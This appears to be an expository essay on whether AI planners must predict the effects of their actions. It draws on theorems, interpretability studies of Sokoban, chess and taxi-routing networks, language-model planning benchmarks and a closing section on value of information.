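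The theorem also assumes an unusually easy environment. The agent can return to any state, so it can try the same action in the same situation many times, whereas someone planning a wedding or a merger gets one attempt. The probabilities also never change, but in real traffic a new bridge or a strike can change them overnight. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which found that agents able to adapt to many such changes must learn a causal model, one that represents what affects what. They say that adapting in this way requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in an unchanging world. Dropping the assumption of a stable world may therefore increase what a planner has to know.

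### Plans written in advance

These theorems about general agents concern policies, and on many goals an open-loop plan cannot match a policy. For example, the printed list of turns for the ten junctions with roadworks succeeds about 35% of the time, while a driver who can see which street is open always gets through. Even if no better list is possible, its failure rate relative to the best policy is about 0.65. An open-loop planner will fail the theorems' standard on such goals however much it knows.

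The goals in the proof are an exception, as Cifuentes's random driver shows. The driver's moves ignore every observation, so they could be written down before the trip. A plan that starts with the correct choice of horn or lights and continues with an enormously long series of random moves would do almost as well as the best policy. An observer could tell from the first line which option the planner had bet on, so the theorem's method would work on written plans too. This matters more in principle than in practice, because nobody would follow such a plan. With a deadline, the best first action would also depend on how quickly the driver could get back to the bridge, so the observer could no longer attribute the choice to P alone.

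The simpler argument about routes A and B carries over better, since the driver chooses between them before leaving home. Anyone who offers a planner alternatives with known odds can find out the planner's estimate of a written plan's chance of success. Suppose the alternative to the list of turns is a road that is open with probability q. A planner that ranks the two correctly will switch from the list to the road when q rises above about 0.35.

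That figure is a forecast for the whole plan, so it would be the same whether each of the ten predictions was 90% reliable or nine were certain and the tenth had a 35% chance of being right. To learn about a single junction, the observer would have to ask about a shorter trip that passes only that one. A planner that has to be right about the full trip and every shorter one needs a forecast for each junction, while a planner that only ranks full trips needs just one number per trip.

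## What networks trained on games and routes turn out to represent

A planner may never have computed the forecast that an observer recovers from its choices. To find out whether it did, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as they have with neural networks that learned to push boxes, play chess and give directions. None of these networks has a separate part for predicting what actions will do, so if they forecast, they learned to in training.

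### Reading and changing a network's activity

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small second model that tries to read some feature from them, such as whether the bridge has jammed. Researchers record the activations for many inputs, train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score:

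score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns for answer k. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probe outputs the answer with the highest score. A complicated probe might compute the feature itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

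A probe may be able to detect a jam on the bridge from a route network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information to choose a road. Researchers can test whether it does with an *intervention*, which changes the activations without changing the input. For example, when the bridge is clear, they could add the probe's weights for "jammed" to the activations. If the network then switches to the ring road, the information affects its choice. Researchers can also set activations to zero or replace them with activations from a different input.

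### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game with a model-free method that uses only rewards, as Q-learning does. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

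*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, after a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest of three sets. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start raised its success on medium levels by about 5%. The board didn't change during the wait, so the gain must have come from the extra computation. This benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It later grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed extra time on the medium levels.

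Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior and left open what happened inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a network of the same design. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in a layer, yet both did far better than probes given the board itself. Their predictions traced connected paths from boxes to targets and became more accurate while the player stood still. The box probe reads something close to an explicit forecast of where the boxes will go.

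The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the direction that leads along the long route to the start of that route. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random weights of similar size. When the choice was between routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

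This shows that the network follows an internal plan, but not how it arrives at one. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They identified 59 "path channels", most of which are board-shaped grids of activations that mark the squares from which a box or the player will move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

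Small sets of weights extend the paths one square at a time. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, these weights add a push to the right from the next square, where the box will be. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned transition model. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. When the researchers made the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

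Model-free training can therefore produce a system that predicts where its actions lead, but its predictions leave a lot out. Each step reduces the player's reward, yet the path channels do not record a path's length. The network tends to choose short paths simply because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives a board and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass. Playing this way, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site.

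The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, then checkmates with a rook. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, its activations should therefore contain information about the rook move, and the researchers expected to find it on the square where the rook lands.

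To test this, they made a small change to each board that spoiled the best move, then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into the network's run on the original board. Copying the activations for the landing square of the follow-up move had an average effect in one layer large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square they had changed and the landing square of the first move, the next most influential square would have cut it only to about 37%. A probe found the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

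These puzzles were unusually likely to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

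The network can also represent a winning line and fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at an earlier layer but chose a different one at the last. A probe could still read the follow-up move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the puzzles the network solved. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, while the later layers increasingly favored safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

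The network also estimates each player's chance of winning from a given board. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. In those cases, a simple version of Karnofsky's loop, which tries each move and scores the resulting board, would have ranked the correct move above the network's choice. The network's moves alone would wrongly suggest that it had failed to detect the win.

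### A chess network that learned from a search engine

Stockfish is a chess program that searches through lines of play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish to train a network that plays without searching. They took the positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The network learned to predict the estimate for a given position and move. It chooses a move by scoring every legal one and picking the highest.

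The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. It can't have done this from memory, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. It was still weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2713 against other programs at 50 milliseconds per move, compared with 2299 for the network.

Stockfish did much of the forecasting before the network played any games. It examined what might follow each move, but the network was trained only on the resulting chance of winning. The network's scores are therefore value estimates learned from another program's explicit forecasts. This supports the reply that planners without forecasts often depend on forecasts made earlier.

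Ruoss and colleagues' network may nevertheless have learned to look ahead as well. Leela's network also learned from search, by training on records of how often a tree search had tried each move, and it came to represent future moves. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks have similar designs and strength, but they did not test whether Ruoss and colleagues' network looks ahead.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, show what may be lost when a network learns only the results of a search. They trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best moves, then tested it on positions unlike any in its training. In ordinary positions, its moves were always legal and 56% were Stockfish's first choice. In positions with extra pieces, such as a third queen, 97% were legal but only about 30% were Stockfish's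 first choice. On boards with up to fifteen knights, 90% were legal and 2% were Stockfish's first choice. The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to strange boards much better than its ability to choose good moves, whereas a program that searches can apply the rules to any position and compute what follows.

### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varied traffic, and a third from random routes through the city.

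On new trips, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. To test whether the networks had also learned a consistent map, the researchers compared different routes to the same intersection. Two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal ways to continue, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after either route. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained with varied traffic 0.05 and the one trained on random routes 0.50.

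The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one. This table shows the percentage of trips that stayed valid, for different chances of a detour at each turn:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data have about 40 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two trips in three would have no detour. The network trained on these routes completed 69% of its trips at that rate, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

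Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw a map from the routes that the third network produced. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, they got a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside this third network and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the network's activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then gave the correct turn from the new position, which it never did without the change. When they put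 an intersection into the activations and gave the network a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets, which is a one-step forecast of where the turn leads.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activations. After many turns, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but impossible at the taxi's real intersection. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, success in their version of the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing the position therefore explains some of the failures, but many trips still failed.

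The rebuttal applies only to the network trained on random routes. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues, using a different probe, had found this network's position 91% of the time, so the exact figure depends on the method. But both groups found that the network almost always failed when detours were frequent. We would expect this difference between the networks if planners learn to forecast only what their task requires. A network trained only on shortest routes can do its task without learning much about what happens after a wrong turn, while one trained on random routes has to predict legal turns all over the city.

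### Forecasts or local rules

Even if these networks can be explained as collections of local rules, they may still be forecasting, as the work on Sokoban shows. "A box pushed right ends up one square to the right" is a local rule, and applying it repeatedly gives a forecast. It gives the result of an action, whereas a rule such as "if the destination is north and the road north is open, take it" gives an action to take.

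The taxi network trained on random routes seems to depend heavily on rules about what to do. Beckmann and colleagues found that its activations include a "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination and favors turns that way. The signal for the current intersection favors turns that are legal there. When they removed the compass, the network still chose legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A driver with a compass and a view of the street signs could choose turns like this without predicting where any street leads. The network may therefore contain a good map without using it to compare routes.

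Changing the network's represented position cannot settle this, because a network with a separate rule for each intersection would also change its turn. Performance in unfamiliar situations is also hard to interpret. The taxi network seemed to have no map when it was often just losing track of its position.

A better experiment would change what the network represents as the result of one action and leave its position and goal alone. Researchers could try to alter a taxi network so that it represents going north from one corner as leading to a dead end. If the network compares routes by where they lead, it should avoid that street several turns in advance, whatever the destination. If it only has rules about which turn to take, its earlier turns should stay the same.

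Jenner and colleagues came close to this in chess. They left the follow-up move in place but blocked the connections that could carry information about what the piece would do after landing. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the probability of the correct first move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the connections for other types of piece had little effect. The network's choice in these puzzles therefore depends on the consequences of a move not yet played. A stricter test would replace those consequences with false ones and check whether the network's choice changes accordingly.

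## Whether language models that write plans can predict their effects

Researchers can ask a language model for a plan and then ask it what the plan's actions would do. If planning requires prediction, a model that predicts badly in a given world should also plan badly there. If models retrieve their plans from text they have seen, disguising a familiar problem should make the plans fail. And if a planner needs to predict only the outcomes that affect its score, a model could plan well while being wrong about everything else, so researchers have to ask it about those outcomes.

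### Prediction and planning in one grid world

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction and planning in a simulated world where a robot moves among rooms, doors and colored objects. The 2026 version covers seven models. The prompt gives the position of every object and the effect of every action, so the models don't have to explore or guess the rules. In the prediction task, a model reads a list of actions and predicts where the robot will end up and which way it will face. In the planning task, the model writes a list of actions that should bring the robot next to a given object, and a program carries them out.

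This table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The last two columns group the planning problems by the length of a reference solution:

| Model | Prediction | Planning | Up to 10 actions | Over 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98.0 | 74.9 | 88.2 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 99.7 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 98.3 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 6.1 |
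| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.6 | 16.8 | 38.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 54.9 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 0.0 |

No model predicts badly and plans well, which fits the view that planning requires prediction. But weaker models tend to be worse at most things, so they could score low on both even if models didn't use predictions when they planned.

The table gives better evidence that prediction is not enough for making good plans. On sequences of 26 or more actions, Kimi-K2.5 predicted the final state correctly 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 77% of the time. But on problems that needed 21 to 30 actions, only 60% of Kimi-K2.5's plans and 48% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans worked.

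Malek and colleagues caution that the prediction task often requires no knowledge of the layout. If the robot never runs into anything, a model can work out where it ends up from the starting position and the list of moves alone, whereas a planner has to know where the obstacles are. The strongest models still predicted accurately on levels with nine rooms, where walls and doors matter more, with 97% for Kimi-K2.5 and 87% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two tasks also used different levels. The researchers left the models' extended reasoning at its default setting, so more reasoning might improve the plans.

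The two Claude models' written reasoning shows one way they planned. They proposed a route made of two straight lines, checked the list of objects for anything in the way, and moved the route over by a row or column if they found something, accepting the first clear route. With this procedure, the models predict very little beyond whether something will block the robot, which is what the plan's success depends on. The procedure fails when every route of this shape is blocked, which happens more often over longer distances.

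In a third task, the models had to break a mission into smaller goals. When a mission needed ten or more goals, no model wrote a list that worked without changes. When a program filled in the missing steps, 53% to 72% of the lists worked. The models often left out doors that the robot would have to open on the way. A model may therefore be able to answer correctly when asked what a closed door does, but still leave the door out of its plan.

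### Tracking effects and judging what is reachable

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on seven kinds of question about planning. These include what an action would change, whether any series of actions could make a certain fact true, which facts every successful plan must make true at some point (called landmarks), and whether a given plan works. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-4o averaged 78% overall but only 52.5% on checking plans. The reasoning model o1-preview averaged 87% overall and 63% on checking plans.

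A harder version, ACPBench-Hard, adds questions about the next action to take and makes models write their own answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave its 1,040 questions to eleven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They then compared statistical explanations of which questions each model got right. The explanation that best balanced accuracy and simplicity used two abilities:

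P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. The function σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first number is 0.9 and the second is 0.2, the model has an 18% chance of answering correctly, and raising the first to 1 would increase this only to 20%.

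The first ability covers immediate effects, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second covers what is reachable and which landmarks a plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly affected the second. Similarly, a person can know what each turn of a Rubik's Cube does without knowing how far a position is from the solved cube. The gap between the two abilities may explain why a model can follow a route accurately but fail to find one.

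Huang and colleagues then varied what they told Qwen3.5-27B about which facts were reachable. With ordinary reasoning, it answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable facts correctly. A verified list of everything reachable raised its accuracy to 70.0%, and a false list lowered it by about 23 percentage points compared with no list. The model's answers therefore depended on this information, but it was bad at producing such a list. When it had to write a program to do so, its accuracy was only 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

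A model that seems to plan without a forecast may have one that its answers don't reflect. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen models to tell valid answers from invalid ones. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. For questions about what an action changes, the probes reached 88%, and in 45% of cases the probe was right when the model was wrong.

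These experiments mostly concern questions about plans. The question closest to planning, about the next action, drew moderately on both abilities. This fits the view that planning requires prediction, but the study did not test whether a model lacking one of these abilities can still write a good plan.

Language models are similarly weak at judging whether a goal is reachable when they write complete plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among fifty. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the possible tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Across all the tests, the systems recognized impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. A model can evidently be fairly good at finding plans without being able to tell when none exists.

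### Familiar problems under new names

Kambhampati's group found that earlier models, including GPT-4, did worse on familiar planning problems when the names in them were disguised. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and transporting packages. Each prompt listed the conditions and effects of every action, much as STRIPS did. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. A separate program checked every plan.

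| System | Standard names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, ignores what the names mean, so disguising them has no effect on it. GPT-4.1's results are what we would expect from a system that retrieves its plans. When the names were disguised, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%, so retrieving text with familiar names cannot explain most of their successes.

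The models might still have recognized the disguised problems. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their rules alone, but it never identified the other four. By Corrêa and colleagues' counts, the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. It therefore planned well even in domains it showed no sign of recognizing.

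A model can also retrieve a strategy instead of a plan. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This strategy works for any arrangement, and the model doesn't have to compare the results of different plans. But to write out all the moves in advance, it still has to keep track of which blocks are on top. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one plan by GPT-5 had 1,729.

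Some language models seem to depend on familiar material when they plan. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten domains. It solved about 80% of new problems in those domains, but its performance collapsed in domains it hadn't been trained on. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that a language model planning directly solved none of the block problems when their actions and objects were renamed.

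Reasoning before answering may help models work with unfamiliar names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, as it solved block problems in which the actions had been renamed. As the model reasoned, its internal representations of the actions became more alike across different sets of names. This suggests that it was working out what each action did, though the same representations could be used either to predict an action's effects or to apply rules about when to use it.

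The newest models also depend heavily on reasoning before they answer. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests planning under constraints in Bangla. With reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7% right and GPT-6 Luna got 85.1%, while no model that answered directly got more than 30.9%. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the reasoning was spent predicting the plan's effects, because a model could also improve by checking its plan against the constraints more carefully.

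Names also help with prediction, so disguising them does not cleanly test for retrieval. A reader who sees an action called "drive" can guess that a truck will leave one city and arrive in another. If the action is called "xqz", the reader has to work this out from the rules. A model that plans by predicting could therefore also do worse on disguised problems. Success on these problems is more informative than failure, because a correct plan with unfamiliar names implies correct predictions about which actions will be possible at each step. An observer can recover those predictions from the plan, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether the models computed them.

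### Indirect effects

Models have had particular trouble with ramifications, or indirect effects. *ACTIONREASONINGBENCH* (Handa, Dolin et al., 2024) added rules that create such effects to standard planning domains. For example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Putting another block on top of a stable one makes the lower block unstable, although the description of the action doesn't mention stability. GPT-4o got none of the questions about these effects right, and o1-preview got 18.4% right.

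Handa and colleagues believe that models must understand the effects of actions before they can plan well. Their benchmark can't confirm this because it doesn't require models to write plans. A model that is wrong about whether a block is stable can still stack it correctly if no action or goal depends on stability.

Later studies found similar errors. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that models sometimes updated only some of the objects that an action affected, or changed objects that the action did not affect. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading models as simulators of an environment, with reasoning switched on. The models gave the right configuration 99% to 100% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 19% to 25% when it changed something.

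One of those models, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, did very well on Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks. Its good planning and poor prediction don't show that a model can plan without predicting, because the two studies used different worlds and the planning tasks listed each action's effects in the prompt. A model would count against the view that planning requires prediction only if it failed to predict the effects that its successful plans rely on.

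Some kinds of change are also harder for a model to learn to follow. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short examples to check long plans. They proved that this is possible if every effect an action lists really changes something. For example, if a lamp is only switched on when it is off and only switched off when it is on, the network can work out whether it is on by counting how many times each action occurs. Learning is harder if someone may switch on a lamp that is already on, because the network then has to find the last action that affected the lamp. It is also hard if one button toggles the lamp, because the network has to work out whether the number of presses is odd or even. They also proved that their method gives no guarantee for some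 problems of both harder kinds, and earlier experiments suggest that transformers usually fail on such problems when the plans get longer.

### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Robots provide a tougher test because nobody can list all the effects of a physical action. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on twelve robotics benchmarks. Before most of the tests, the model studied successful demonstrations and wrote a package of notes, code and stored movements. It then looked up suitable movements and adapted them to the scene, much as CHEF adapted recipes. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, this raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit shrank when the new tasks were less like the demonstrations.

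GPT-6 Astra also made up for bad forecasts by trying again. When the researchers allowed ten times as many steps on the RoboDojo benchmark, the model's success rate roughly tripled to 81.9%. On real robots, safety and mechanical limits made it much harder to gain from extra attempts. In a household test without demonstrations, the model tended to focus on the current step and lose track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

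*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks that require a robot to line up objects precisely and anticipate the physical consequences of its movements. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra completed 11.1% of these tasks, compared with 76.0% on a more ordinary benchmark. Poor prediction may explain part of this gap, but the harder tasks also require finer control of the robot's arm, so the gap doesn't measure prediction alone.

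### Agents with access to a simulator

If poor forecasts were the main thing holding models back, perfect forecasts should help them a lot. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They gave nine models that can process images four kinds of task, including navigation and Sokoban, and let the models test an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it.

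Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, one did the same and two did slightly better. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48% overall and from 77% to 89% on one of the four tasks. When the researchers made the models use the simulator before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

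Many failures came from models that kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Other models used the simulator only to confirm a first guess, not to compare it with alternatives. The study therefore shows that a planner that can make forecasts must also decide which ones to make and how to use them, not that forecasts are useless for planning. Karnofsky's loop handled both decisions by trying every action and keeping the best.

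Forecasts from a learned model have also had mixed effects. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) gave an agent several such models in four test settings. The agent's success rate was higher with the most accurate model than with none in three settings (26% versus 24%, 51% versus 49%, and 52% versus 44%), but lower in the fourth (63% versus 66%).

Agents often fail to check even the present state of the world. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let agents inspect a simulated world between actions, and ended the attempt if an agent tried something impossible. The best success rate was 40%, down from 78% when agents planned in advance. Acting step by step was no harder, because an agent could still have written a full plan first and then carried it out. The agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from impossible actions.

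### Errors in prediction and errors in action

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, looked at whether a model's picture of the world goes wrong before its actions do. Their agents kept a written record of the state and updated it after each step. The researchers made the tasks harder until the agents began to fail. In 71% to 78% of the failed attempts they analyzed, the record became unreliable before the agent tried an impossible action, typically two steps before. In at most 3%, the impossible action came first.

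This order fits the view that good actions depend on an accurate model of the world. But Song and Cai designed the agent to choose its actions from the record, so we would expect errors in the record to cause bad actions. The record also described the present, not what would happen next.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, interfered with prediction directly. Developers sometimes train agents to predict what they will observe after an action, in the hope that this will help them act. Che and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in this way, but gave one version observations that belonged to other actions. Another version received rewards at random. They then tested all the versions on household tasks in a text game:

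| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Correct observations | 57% | 37% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 35% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% |

Training on wrong observations made the model much worse at prediction, but its actions improved almost as much as they did with correct observations. In these tests the model could choose from a list of allowed actions. When it had to come up with actions itself, the version trained on wrong observations completed 15% of tasks, compared with 9% for the version trained on correct ones. Much of the improvement seems to have come from other changes in behavior. All the trained versions considered more alternatives and spent less time repeating the same steps.

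In one example, the model was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It predicted that it could not heat the apple because the apple was not inside the microwave. It tried anyway, and the game heated the apple.

This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that a model must predict better to act better. But the model could try an action in the game and see the result, which a planner writing a full plan in advance cannot do. The measure of prediction also relied on what the model wrote when asked, and Huang and colleagues' probes suggest that a model can have better forecasts than the ones it writes.

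### A decisive test

None of these experiments shows that language models need to compute forecasts in order to plan. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the false dead end for the taxi network, by changing a model's forecast of one action and then asking it for complete plans. They could use an invented world, so that the model has no plans to retrieve, and let the model learn that world's rules from examples of actions and their results.

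Suppose the model learns that pulling a red lever opens the north gate. The researchers could alter its activations so that it predicts the lever will open the south gate instead, then check with both questions and probes that the prediction has changed. They would then ask it for a plan to get through each gate. A model that plans by forecasting should now use the red lever for the south gate and look for another way through the north gate. A model that has only learned the rule "for the north gate, pull the red lever" should still use the lever for the north gate.

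Making the forecast false is more informative than erasing it, because erasing it might worsen the plans simply by damaging the model. Damage would be unlikely to make the model start using the red lever for the south gate, especially in problems unlike any it had seen.

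## Which outcomes a planner can safely ignore

Whether or not a planner computes forecasts, it can take account of only a small part of what a plan would change. For a planner that scores roads by travel time, the outcomes of taking the bridge road fall into three groups:

- *Decisive outcomes* can change which plan gets the best score. A jam on the bridge is one.
- *Unscored harms* matter to people but not to the score, such as noise outside the houses.
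- *Trivial outcomes* matter to neither, such as how many times the car's wheels turn.

A planner that is wrong about jams will recommend slower roads. Being wrong about the noise or the wheels doesn't affect its travel times, so competence alone gives it no reason to predict either. It can safely ignore the wheels, but people in the houses may lose sleep if it ignores the noise. Changing the score can move an outcome from one group to another, as it did with the noise when the city added ten minutes for noisy mornings.

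### When a better estimate is worth nothing

A planner can safely ignore some facts even though they affect a plan's score. Decision analysts identify these facts by asking whether any plausible value would change the ranking of the plans. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes, or 60 if the bridge is closed, and route B takes 40. Route A is faster on average whenever the chance p that the bridge is open is above 2/3. If the planner is sure that p is between 0.75 and 0.95, route A's average could be anywhere from 31.5 to 37.5 minutes, but it is always below 40, so a better estimate of p would not help the planner choose a route.

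If the plausible range includes 2/3, a better estimate may be worth something, and a formula gives the amount:

value of information = average score if the planner learns the fact before choosing − average score if it chooses without it

Felli and Hazen point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999) that the value of learning a fact equals the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Route A then averages 39 minutes, so the planner picks it. Learning that p is 0.5 would make the planner switch to route B and save 5 minutes, while learning that p is 0.9 would change nothing. Learning p is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 minutes per trip.

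Knowing how often the bridge is open is different from knowing whether it is open this morning. If it is open on 85% of mornings (p = 0.85), a more exact figure would save the driver no time, but checking the bridge before leaving would save an average of 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes. On the 15% of mornings when the bridge is closed, the driver would save 20 minutes by taking route B instead of making a 60-minute trip.

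Testing facts one at a time can also mislead. Suppose route A has two bridges side by side and takes 60 minutes if both are closed and 30 minutes otherwise. Each is closed on 30% of mornings, independently of the other. If the planner learns that one bridge is closed, route A still averages 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 minutes and remains the better choice, so knowing about only one bridge saves no time. Knowing about both saves an average of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 minutes, because the planner can save 20 minutes by switching routes when both are closed. A planner that dismissed each bridge separately would miss this saving.

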